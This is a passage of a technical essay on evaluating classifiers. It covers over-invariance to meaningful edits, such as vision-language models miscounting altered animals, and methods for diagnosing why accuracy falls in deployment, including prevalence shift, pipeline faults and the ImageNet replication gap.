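An earlier study, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), showed how much a photograph can change without affecting a network's output. The researchers built an image classifier that can also run backwards. It turns each image into 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet category, and a much longer list of leftover numbers that play no part in the classification. Together, the scores and the leftover numbers determine the image exactly. The researchers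 combined the scores from one photograph with the leftover numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first photograph for all 1,000 categories.

This classifier was reasonably accurate for its time. It misclassified 29.5% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 30.4% for the standard network ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. A similar attack also worked on an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards.

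Jacobsen and colleagues blamed cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards a network for giving the right category a high probability. If fur alone identifies the dogs in the training photographs, for example, the network gains little by learning about snouts. The researchers proposed training a second network to predict the category from the leftover numbers, while training the first to keep information about the category out of them.

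### Small edits that change a digit

The 2018 study put no limit on the size of an edit, which makes failures easy to find. Any classifier that sometimes mistakes a 3 for an 8 will fail if an edit can replace an 8 with one of the 3s it misreads. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore looked for small edits to handwritten digits that change what people see. They measured size either by the number of altered pixels or by the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

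Their program worked as follows:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8.
2. Search the training images of all other digits for the closest match, allowing small shifts and rotations. This might be a 3.
3. Change the 8 to look more like the 3, within the size limit. When the limit concerns the number of pixels, sort the pixels that differ into clusters and change only some of the clusters.

The program made its edits without using a classifier, so the researchers could use the same edits to test many classifiers. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of people chose the same new digit.

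When the program limited the number of pixels it changed, 55 of its 100 edits succeeded, with a median of 25 altered pixels. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, 21% of edits succeeded, and when the limit was 0.4, 37% did. Edits made by hand succeeded 88% of the time at the 0.4 limit.

The researchers then tested the classifiers only on the images for which people's most common answer had changed. The table shows how often three of the classifiers agreed with the new human answer. The "hardened" network had been trained against worst-case changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and Binary-ABS turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying the image.

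| Images | Ordinary network | Hardened network | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Few pixels altered | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The ordinary network did badly too, but the robust ones did worse. (The edits of up to 0.3 are harder than those of up to 0.4 because a successful small edit leaves more of the old digit in place.)

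Binary-ABS can miss changes that should alter its answer. If it treats every pixel darker than 0.5 as black, it removes faint noise on a black background, which makes it robust to that noise. But it also removes added strokes with a brightness of 0.4. If somebody uses such strokes to turn a 1 into a 4, a person sees a 4, while the classifier receives the same black-and-white image as before.

A mathematical guarantee of robustness did not prevent this. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certificate for 87% of the test images, which proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.4 could not move the model's answer away from the original label. Across all 100 of the program's edits at that limit, the model matched the original label 96% of the time but people's answers only 63% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would have scored about the same. The proof was correct, but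 it guaranteed the original label even where an edit had made that label wrong. On the 50 handmade edits, the model agreed with people 12% of the time.

### Why training against one fault can worsen the other

To make a classifier less sensitive to changes in its input, developers often set a limit on the size of the change and penalise the classifier in training whenever a change within that limit leads to a wrong answer. They judge answers against the original label, so they assume that no change within the limit alters the correct answer.

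This assumption fails if a harmless change can be larger than one that matters. Moving a handwritten 3 slightly to the left might alter 60 pixels but leaves it a 3, while closing the gaps on its left side might alter only 20 pixels and turn it into an 8. If the pixel limit is high enough to cover the shift, the training also teaches the classifier to call the new 8 a 3. A limit of 15 would avoid this, but the training would then give no protection against the shift.

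A better measure of size would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image by finding the closest labelled one. Tramèr and colleagues also show that the problem extends to photographs, where replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is, by one common measure, as large a change as adding random noise that people can't see.

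A test of the trade-off used networks trained with limits from 0 to 0.4 per pixel. As the limit rose, the networks became more robust in the usual sense but agreed with people less often on the edits that had changed the digit. Even limits below 0.1 made the networks more over-invariant than one without this training. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 was more over-invariant even to edits of 0.3 and above, whereas protection against over-sensitivity usually stops near the training limit.

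An ordinary test set doesn't reveal this because it contains no such images. The digits in MNIST are centred and tidy, so crude features can identify them. The number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and remains so after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it would be a poor one elsewhere. When the researchers also shifted and rotated the training digits, making such shortcuts less useful, the networks agreed with people more often. Those trained with large limits were still worse than the undefended network.

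In 2020, researchers could train strongly robust networks only on these small pictures of digits, so the experiments show that the trade-off can occur but not how large it is in a current system. The argument about size limits still applies to any dataset when a developer uses a simple measure of distance to decide which changes a classifier should ignore.

### A dog with five legs

More recent studies found over-invariance not caused by training against distortions. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading models pictures of familiar things with one element added, removed or replaced, such as a puma with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes or a chessboard with a missing row. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models scored 100% on 66 unaltered images. On the altered images, they averaged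 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were correct for the familiar version instead.

The models' accuracy varied widely between topics. They counted animal legs correctly 2.12% of the time and chess pieces 26.25% of the time. The overall average also includes a set of optical illusions in which half the pictures were unaltered, and the models scored 50.87% on that set. The average for the other six topics is 11.4%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures were hard for them too.

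Several checks suggest that the models recognised the object and then recalled the usual number. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. For the leg-counting pictures, a simple classifier given only the output of the models' image-processing parts was right 95.26% of the time, so the information about the extra leg had reached the models. When asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right for 100% of the original images and 25.11% of the altered ones across all topics.

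Scores have since risen, but unevenly. The Chinese technology company ByteDance published a comparison alongside its Seed 2.0 models, which the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes. The comparison includes seven results on this test, ranging from 21.4% to 77.4%. The highest score is probably ByteDance's own, because its *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* calls the company's result industry-leading. Even the highest-scoring model answers wrongly more than a fifth of the time, although the test's unaltered pictures were easy for every model in 2025.

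A newer test avoids some of the weaknesses of the old one. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They kept most of the counts small because models are worse at counting large numbers of objects, even in ordinary pictures. For each picture, 25 people had a few seconds to choose from four answers. The majority answer was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones.

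The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, they gave the usual number 39.1% of the time and some other wrong number 11.4% of the time. If the models simply couldn't count, their errors would be spread over more numbers. They gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when a part was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when there were extra parts.

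A good score on ordinary pictures did not guarantee a good score on altered ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Google's Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model that anyone can download, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures.

These figures come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they may understate what the models can do. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for four open models, their average on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the animal harder to recognise, raised the full group's score by 4.3 points.

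Letting a model compare the two pictures doesn't reliably help either. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested this with two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in five domains. GPT-5 answered 39.9% of the medical questions correctly when it received both the original and the altered image, 8.4 points more than with the altered image alone. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.1% with both, 5.3 points less than with the altered image alone.

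### Close variants of easy questions

Models can also miss a change in the wording of a familiar question. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four easy questions, some about pictures. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The researchers asked 18 recent models each question six times.

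The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, their average fell to 85.8%. One mistake in 16 answers counts as failure, so even a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each answer would get all 16 right only 85% of the time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

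Failures rarely affected a whole family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three wrong only 11 times in total. An evaluator who had tried only one of the other three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

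This exam measures consistency, which doesn't isolate over-invariance because a variant may or may not have the same right answer as the original question. The errors are better evidence of over-invariance. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. It might, for instance, give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers in the study. Errors in visual perception were far more common, at 73% of wrong answers. The 8% and 73% figures are approximate because another language model sorted the errors. They are also a poor guide to ordinary questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development.

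### When an edited picture can stand in for a changed world

These tests give a rabbit extra ears by altering an image file, which is a record change. If the original had been a photograph of a real rabbit, the animal would still have two ears. In CounterCount there was no real rabbit, since an image generator made both pictures. "Four" is the right answer only because the question is about what the picture shows.

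Evaluators usually want to know how the classifier will respond when the world itself changes. An edited picture can help with that if it closely resembles what the same camera would have recorded after the change. In terms of the causal model, the edit should imitate an intervention on the target that leaves the capture process and all unrelated causes alone. The edit must also show the natural consequences of the change. If an editor removes a car from a picture of a car park but leaves its shadow, the result matches neither the old scene nor the new one. A growing tumour may push the surrounding tissue aside, so pasting a bright spot onto a scan may not imitate it well.

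The change should also be one that the classifier could encounter in use. Five-legged dogs are so rare that a sensible observer might distrust a picture of one. A million photographs of dogs might include 10 dogs that really have five legs and another 1,000 that only seem to, because of a shadow or a second dog behind the first. A dog that appears to have five legs would then have five only about 1% of the time. "Four" would be the best answer to how many legs the dog has, even though it is a bad description of the picture.

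This could excuse some of the models' errors, but probably not most of them. Alzahrani and colleagues made it clear that the question was about the picture by telling the models that some images were digitally altered and adding, "Count only what you actually see." The models' average on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, so most of their errors remained. People scored 97.5% without the instruction and 97.8% with it.

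A test with impossible animals can show whether a model uses the image or relies on memory. It can't predict how often a model will miss a broken part on an assembly line or a new tumour. To estimate that, the evaluator needs plausible changes, ideally including some real ones. A fixed camera can photograph a car park before and after a car leaves, and a hospital may have scans of a patient from before and after an illness. In real pairs, however, the light, the patient's position or the scanner may also have changed. If a classifier does equally well on real and edited pairs, the edits are more credible as a substitute.

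### Making the edits and checking for artefacts

A good edit changes the fact in question and as little else as possible, and people who haven't been told the intended answer agree on the new answer. In text, changing a few words is often enough. Kaushik and colleagues (2019), cited by Tramèr and colleagues, asked people to change the meaning of documents with as few alterations as possible. In a film review, an editor might replace "I was sorry when it ended" with "I was sorry it took so long to end".

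Gardner and colleagues introduced the term "contrast set" in 2020 for a small group of slightly altered versions of one test item, whose right answers usually differ from the original's. Experts on the task write them by hand. The evaluator can report the share of sets in which the classifier gets every item right, which is a stricter measure than average accuracy.

Sometimes an evaluator knows which way an answer should move but not how far. Ribeiro and colleagues included directional tests for such cases in CheckList, their 2020 method for testing language software. For example, if a program estimates how favourable a review is, adding "The ending was dreadful" to the review should not raise the estimate. The evaluator does not have to decide whether the right score is now 0.6 or 0.5. The test is lenient, however, since a program whose estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.89 passes. An evaluator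 who needs a stricter test can set a minimum change in advance.

Edits to text often follow a pattern. If most of them reverse a review's meaning by adding "not", a classifier can do well by treating every "not" as a sign of a negative review. The test should therefore include sentences in which "not" leaves the verdict unchanged, such as "I could not stop laughing" in a review of a comedy.

A subtler problem is that image generators may share the biases of the models under test. When Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Anyone who relied on the prompt without checking the image would have marked the correct answer, "four", as an error. After inspecting the pictures, the researchers kept 91 of their 100 kinds of animal. Kelly and colleagues also removed 115 of 251 item families that had already passed a test with human readers,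 because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or grading problems.

Diseases and their treatments tend to appear together in medical images, which makes it difficult to edit out one without the other. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air around it, so a classifier trained on chest X-rays may learn to rely on the tube. To test for this, the evaluator needs an X-ray that shows the tube but no collapse. However, a generator trained on similar X-rays may erase the tube along with the collapse. The classifier would then correctly answer "no collapse", and the evaluator would miss the shortcut.

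RadEdit, introduced by Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues in 2023, uses masks to limit unwanted changes to an image. One mask marks the area that the generator should change, and another marks what it must preserve, such as a chest tube when the edit removes a collapsed lung. The edited image still isn't a record of a real patient, so no biopsy or follow-up scan can confirm its new label. A radiologist can confirm only that the image no longer shows a collapsed lung.

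Even a convincing edit may contain traces that people can't see, such as unusually smooth texture. As with distorted images, a control is useful. The evaluator can make a sham edit, using the same tool to erase a healthy part of the lung and redraw it, or to replace a dog's leg with another in the same place. If the classifier changes its answer about as often after sham edits as after real ones, it is probably reacting to traces of the tool.

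A model's answer can also change by chance rather than because of the edit. Language models may give different answers to the same question on different tries, as the exam by Kelly and colleagues shows. The evaluator should therefore repeat both the original question and the edited one. If a model alternates between "four" and "five" for an ordinary dog, an answer of "five" for the altered dog does not show that the model responded to the edit.

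### Reporting the two scores side by side

A single accuracy figure can hide either fault. The table shows this with two invented classifiers. The first row gives their accuracy on records that were altered while the truth stayed the same, and the second gives their accuracy on cases where the truth changed. The other rows combine these two accuracies.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
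| Truth unchanged | 98% | 90% |
| Truth changed | 20% | 85% |
| Combined, 90% unchanged and 10% changed | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Combined, half of each | 59% | 87.5% |

With the 90/10 mix, A leads slightly, although it misses four out of five real changes. With a 50/50 mix, B leads by 28.5 points. The classifiers are the same in both rows, so the ranking depends on the mix, which the test's designer may have chosen for convenience.

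If a share *s* of cases has changed, A's combined accuracy is 98 − 78*s* and B's is 90 − 5*s*. These are equal when *s* is about 11%. An evaluator who knows the truth will change in 2% of cases could therefore prefer A, provided all errors are equally bad. But missing a new tumour is usually worse than a false alarm. If an error on a changed case does ten times as much harm as one on an unchanged case, B is the better choice once *s* exceeds about 1.2%. Reporting the two scores separately lets each user apply their own estimates of *s* and of the harm each error does.

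An evaluation should report the number of cases next to each score, because changed cases take a lot of work to make and there are often few of them. With 100 changed cases, A's score of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is enough to reverse a lead of 0.7 points in the 90/10 mix.

If every original case has both a distorted version and one whose correct answer has changed, the evaluator can also report how often a classifier gets both right. This share must be between 18% and 20% for A and between 75% and 85% for B. A classifier that always keeps its answer or always changes it scores zero.

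Finally, evaluators should separate the errors on changed cases into old answers and other wrong answers, as CounterCount does. Suppose A gets 80 of 100 changed cases wrong. If it gave the old answer in 75 of them, it is ignoring the changes, and its developers should look for a shortcut or for training that has made it too stable. If it gave the old answer in only 10 and some other wrong answer in 70, it responds to the changes but misreads them, and the developers should improve how well it recognises the new cases.

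## Finding out why accuracy fell in use

When evaluators alter a record or a scene themselves, they know the cause of any change in the classifier's answers. Once a classifier is in use, they see the change first and then have to find its cause, and they may have to do so without labels. In the churn data that Leest and colleagues use, the company does not learn whether a customer has left until 37 days after the model makes its prediction.

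### What a wrong repair costs

Suppose a scanner gives one reading per patient. Healthy patients' readings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0, 1), and sick patients' readings follow N(2, 1). Half the patients are sick. The classifier labels a patient sick when the reading is above 1, and it is right 84.1% of the time.

One month, the average reading rises from 1 to 1.5. The scanner may have drifted and now be adding 0.5 to every reading, or the scanner may be fine and the share of patients who are sick may have risen from 50% to 75%. That rise would also give an average of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after each possible response.

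| Cause | Do nothing | Subtract 0.5 from each reading | Lower the threshold to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner drifted | 81.2% | 84.1% | 73.0% |
| More patients are sick | 84.1% | 75.2% | 87.3% |

If the scanner drifted, subtracting 0.5 undoes the damage. If more patients are sick, there is no damage to undo, because the classifier is still right about 84.1% of the sick and 84.1% of the healthy. Subtracting 0.5 then makes it miss more sick patients, who are now the majority. The right response is to lower the threshold, since a patient with a borderline reading is now more likely to be sick. The best threshold is

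1 − ½ × ln(share sick / share healthy) = 1 − ½ × ln 3 ≈ 0.45

Either wrong repair costs 8 or 9 points compared with doing nothing.

An evaluator can't tell the two causes apart from the average reading, but might be able to from the spread. The standard deviation of all the readings stays at 1.41 if the scanner drifted and falls to 1.32 if more patients are sick. With 1,000 readings, the evaluator could probably detect this difference. But the comparison works only if sick and healthy patients' readings each still look as they did before. A new form of the disease, or a scanner fault that also changes the spread, could mislead the evaluator.

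### Two ways to estimate performance without new labels

The music streaming service that Leest and colleagues describe has the same problem when its records show a drop in listening. Established methods estimate a model's current performance from older, labelled cases, but each assumes a particular cause of the change.

Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. It weights each old case by how common its record is now divided by how common it was before. In the failed-join example, 800 of the 1,000 customers were active, and 5% of them left. The other 200 were inactive, and 50% of them left. Suppose the model predicts that all inactive customers will leave and all active ones will stay. It is right about 760 active and 100 inactive customers, an accuracy of 86%.

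The database now shows 400 active and 600 inactive customers. Importance weighting therefore counts each old active customer 0.5 times and each old inactive customer 3 times. This gives 380 + 300 = 680 right answers, or an estimated accuracy of 68%. The estimate is correct if 400 customers really have become inactive and are now as likely to leave as other inactive customers.

Optimal transport assumes that the way cases are recorded has changed. It pairs each new record with an old one, keeping the total difference between paired records as small as possible, and assumes that each new case has the same outcome as its partner. Only 200 of the old customers were inactive, so 400 of the 600 "inactive" records have to be paired with old active customers, of whom 20 left. The model is then right about 380 customers recorded as active and 120 recorded as inactive (100 + 20), for an accuracy of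 50%. This is correct if the join failed, because the 400 customers are then no more likely to leave than before.

Leest and colleagues compared these two methods on their churn model, where the wrong one did worse than assuming no change. To simulate the causes, they made inactive customers more common, set the recorded activity of a random half of the customers to zero, or did both. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines the share of flagged customers who leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags.

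| What changed | Assume unchanged performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred, the best estimate came from assuming that neither had. This is probably a coincidence. The error of that estimate is the amount by which F1 changed, which was smaller with both changes than with either alone. This suggests that their effects partly cancelled out.

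### Recreating the changes on labelled cases

Leest and colleagues propose using pipeline logs to find out what changed in the recording, and then recreating both kinds of change on old cases with known outcomes:

1. Choose a reference batch of labelled cases from a period when the model worked well.
2. Compare the pipeline's logs from then and now. They may show how many joins failed, how old the activity figures were and which version of the software processed each row.
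3. Introduce the same faults into the reference batch. If ages are now missing from 60% of rows, delete ages at that rate and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does. If the activity figures are a week out of date, replace the reference figures with those from a week earlier.
4. Reweight the reference cases to match today's population, using only information that the faults did not affect.
5. Run the model on these cases and compare its answers with the known labels.

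To estimate how much a repair would help, an engineer reruns the test without the fault. The difference between the two scores is the expected gain.

The researchers tested this on 12 public datasets from the TableShift collection and on data about churn, trip durations and loan defaults. They added simulated faults to these datasets, whose populations already differed between the reference and evaluation batches. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the fault was missing data.

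| Method | TableShift | Churn | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume unchanged performance | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 |
| Importance weighting | 3.99 | 9.87 | 3.45 |
| Optimal transport | 12.22 | 15.71 | 4.22 |
| Recreate only the fault | 3.95 | 10.23 | 3.08 |
| Recreate the fault and reweight the population | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 |

Recreating both changes usually gave the smallest error, as it also did for outdated data and for changes in how the pipeline calculates features. But its error on the churn data was still large, at nearly 7 points, and assuming performance was unchanged did slightly better on loan defaults. The results were more consistent for estimates of the gain from a repair, which reweighting the population improved for every combination of dataset, fault and performance measure.

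A simulated 12-week deployment of the churn model shows how an engineer might use the estimates to choose repairs, and why the size of a fault in the logs is a poor guide to which repair should come first. In week 6, a join that supplied customer profiles failed for many customers, but repairing it would hardly have helped. Correcting how the pipeline translated payment codes would have helped more. In week 9, the most valuable repair was fixing an error in monetary units. The method identified this repair, but a version without population reweighting estimated that it would do slight harm. In week 12, restoring up-to-date activity figures would have lowered F1, because the model would have missed more of the customers who left.

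The method failed in week 8, when performance dropped sharply but the estimate did not. The churn rate had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons that Leest and colleagues could not establish. More generally, reweighting old labels can't reveal that customers have started leaving for new reasons. Faults in the data can also interfere with the reweighting. If the activity figures are out of date, an engineer can match the current mix of ages and countries, but not a recent change in listening among otherwise similar customers.

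The experiments also gave the method an advantage, since the researchers knew which faults they had introduced. In one test with four simultaneous faults, they hid some of the faults, and the estimates improved steadily as they revealed more. They did not test what happens when an engineer blames the wrong fault.

### Identifying a shift from images alone

Hospitals often have no log entry that explains a change in their images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for identifying the kind of shift from the images and the classifier's outputs, without new labels. The method distinguishes between prevalence shift, covariate shift (a change in the images' characteristics) and a mixture of both.

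The method first checks whether anything has changed. One test compares the classifier's output probabilities for new images with those for a reference set. Another compares the images themselves, which a neural network has summarised as lists of numbers. This network learned from images without labels, so its summaries are not limited to signs of the disease. If either test finds a significant difference, the method continues:

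1. Estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs.
2. Resample the reference images so that they have this prevalence.
3. Compare the image summaries again. If the difference has gone, report a prevalence shift.
4. If a difference remains, compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report a covariate shift.

Both kinds of test are needed because they detect different things. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, whereas nearly all the image tests detected at least 80%. The output test also detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women among chest X-ray patients. But it was much better than the image tests at detecting changes in prevalence.

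Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, creating each shift by choosing which images to include. With 500 images, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time on average. The average was 89% for changes of scanner or image source, with 250 exams used for mammography. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, and the method correctly identified 85% of them with 1,000 images.

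However, the correct output is "covariate shift" both when a hospital changes scanners and when the share of women among its patients falls from 44% to 25%. The method therefore does not separate record changes from world changes, except when the world change is a change in prevalence. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding information such as patients' age and sex, which would help if the hospital records the characteristic that changed.

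Resampling the reference images by class also works only if P(X ∣ Y) stays the same, meaning that sick patients' images look as they did before, and so do healthy patients'. Roschewitz and colleagues instead define prevalence shift as a change in P(Y) that leaves P(Y ∣ X) the same. But with P(X ∣ Y) fixed, a change in P(Y) also changes P(Y ∣ X). In the scanner example, a patient with a reading of exactly 1 had a 50% chance of being sick before the disease spread and has a 75% chance afterwards. If the disease starts to look different, the method will probably report a covariate shift, and a hospital might wrongly send for a scanner technician.

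### What a change in prevalence does to the scores

A performance measure can fall even if a classifier is as good as ever at recognising both the sick and the healthy. Suppose it flags 90% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy. If half of 1,000 patients are sick, it finds 450 of them, misses 50 and raises 50 false alarms. F1 is

2 × 450 / (2 × 450 + 50 + 50) = 0.90

If only 5% are sick, the classifier finds 45, misses 5 and raises 95 false alarms, so F1 falls to 90 / 190, or 0.47. Accuracy is 90% in both cases. An evaluator who monitors only F1 could easily conclude that the classifier had broken.

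Accuracy can also change with the mix of groups if the classifier recognises one group better than the other. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 medical image tasks. They compared scores from balanced test sets with scores from sets in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. Without adjustment, accuracy differed by up to 0.18 and F1 by up to 0.46. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers in each class, does not depend on prevalence.

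Prevalence also affects calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of disease really are sick. When the disease becomes more common, its probabilities are too low. For a classifier that was calibrated before, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of sick to healthy) / (old ratio of sick to healthy)

For a scanner reading of 1, the old odds of being sick were 1 to 1. The ratio of sick to healthy has tripled, from 1 to 3, so the new odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

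In Godau and colleagues' experiments, calibration got worse as the classes became less balanced. Temperature scaling, a popular repair that divides all of a classifier's raw scores by the same number, was not enough. Adding a separate constant for each class, and weighting the calibration cases by the expected prevalence, kept the calibration error close to zero. Combining this with a matching decision rule lowered the average penalty for errors by 25% compared with leaving the classifier unchanged. Few researchers seem to make such corrections. Of 53 publications that had used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

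Godau and colleagues also recommend reporting expected cost, which for two classes is

expected cost = share sick × miss rate × cost of a miss + share healthy × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

An evaluator can estimate a classifier's expected loss by combining the error rates from an old test with the current prevalence. Suppose a miss has a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1. The classifier that is right for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones then has an expected loss of 0.55 per patient when half are sick and 0.145 when 5% are sick.

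These corrections need an estimate of the new prevalence but no new labels, so they are attractive when labels arrive late. They assume that the disease causes the image and that neither the capture process nor the appearance of the disease has changed. The drifted scanner violates the assumption about the capture process, and applying the corrections to it lowers accuracy from 81.2% to 73.0%.

### Replacing the classifier

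A classifier's answers can also change because somebody has retrained or replaced it. Engineers may rule this out too quickly if the old and new versions are equally accurate. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, shows that equal accuracy does not make two models interchangeable as measuring instruments. She calls a learned measurement stable if different versions of a model, all acceptable under the same training and testing procedure, give about the same value for the same observation.

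To show how this can fail, Žliobaitė trained two simple models to infer temperature from an air-quality station's readings. Both used humidity, and each also used its own set of chemical sensors. On data from a later period, the models had similar average errors, about equally reliable confidence intervals, and similar sensitivity to random sensor noise. But the difference between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature.

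If an operator replaced one of these models with the other, the recorded temperatures could show a trend that never happened. A hospital that uses a classifier's outputs to track how common a disease is could see a false trend for the same reason. Žliobaitė gives one demonstration, with two linear models and sensors chosen to illustrate the point, so we can't tell how often the problem occurs. It is easy to check for by running the old and new models on the same records for a while, although if they disagree, the comparison won't show which one is right.

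### When the new test set is the problem

A drop in accuracy may also come from how an evaluator chose the new test cases. In the best-known example, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set to find out whether developers had tuned their models so often on the original images that the scores had become misleading. They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and followed the original labelling procedure closely. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The model that scored best on the original images went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

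Recht and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Chance could explain only about 1 point either way, given the number of photographs.
- If developers had tuned their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, each additional point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Tuning could still have cost every model the same amount.
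- The new photographs could be harder. The researchers considered this the most likely explanation.

To control for difficulty, they had used a measure called selection frequency. Annotators see a set of photographs and the name of an object, and select the photographs that show it. A photograph that 9 out of 10 annotators select has a selection frequency of 90%. The researchers chose new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original ones. They also built two test sets with easier photographs:

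| Test set | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | – |
| New, matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| New, at least 70% for each photograph | 85% | −3.2 points |
| New, highest available | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs clearly affects accuracy, but the result on the matched set is puzzling because the models did much worse on its photographs even though they appear slightly easier than the originals.

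*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this drop to noise in the selection frequencies, which arose because Recht and colleagues had shown each photograph to only about ten annotators. Suppose, for illustration, that every photograph is either a clear one that 90% of all annotators would select or an unclear one that 50% would select. The original test set has already gone through a quality check, so 900 of every 1,000 photographs are clear. Among the unchecked candidates from Flickr, only 100 of every 1,000 are clear.

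Exactly 8 out of 10 annotators select a clear photograph 19.4% of the time and an unclear one 4.4% of the time. The original set therefore has about 174 clear photographs and 4 unclear ones with this score, and their true selection frequency averages 89%. The candidates include about 19 clear photographs and 40 unclear ones with this score, and their average is 63%. The two groups have the same measured frequency, but the new photographs are much harder because more of them reached 8 out of 10 by luck.

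Engstrom and colleagues tested this explanation by showing each photograph from both sets to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set scored 4.5 points lower, although it had earlier appeared to score 2 points higher. After correcting for the remaining noise, they estimated that 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy were still unexplained, give or take 1.5 points. Noisy selection measurements therefore accounted for about 8 points. In a separate check on the original data, matching with five annotators instead of ten increased the drop from 12 to 14 points, as expected if the explanation is correct.

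The 11.7-point drop is real, since the models did get more of the new photographs wrong. But it would be wrong to conclude that they lose this much accuracy on new photographs of the same difficulty. The error was in the measurement used to choose photographs for the test. The cameras were not faulty, and the objects had not changed.

Labels may explain part of the drop too. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues point out that a photograph of a desk may also show a lamp and a keyboard, but the test accepts only one answer. Photographs with several valid labels appear to be more common in the new set. When the researchers let each of 315 models give as many answers as a photograph had valid labels, the gap in accuracy between the two sets shrank substantially. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions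 for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), only about half of the new photographs have exactly one valid label.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Engstrom and colleagues. Annotators may be less likely to select a photograph in which the named object is one of several, so the two explanations could apply to some of the same photographs. We therefore can't add their effects together.

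Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a later relabelling of ImageNet to estimate that 11.1% of the original test labels are wrong. Among the photographs where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 67% in the new test set. An evaluator who tries to explain a drop in accuracy by studying only the cases that every model missed may therefore spend most of the time looking at label errors.

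### An order for the investigation

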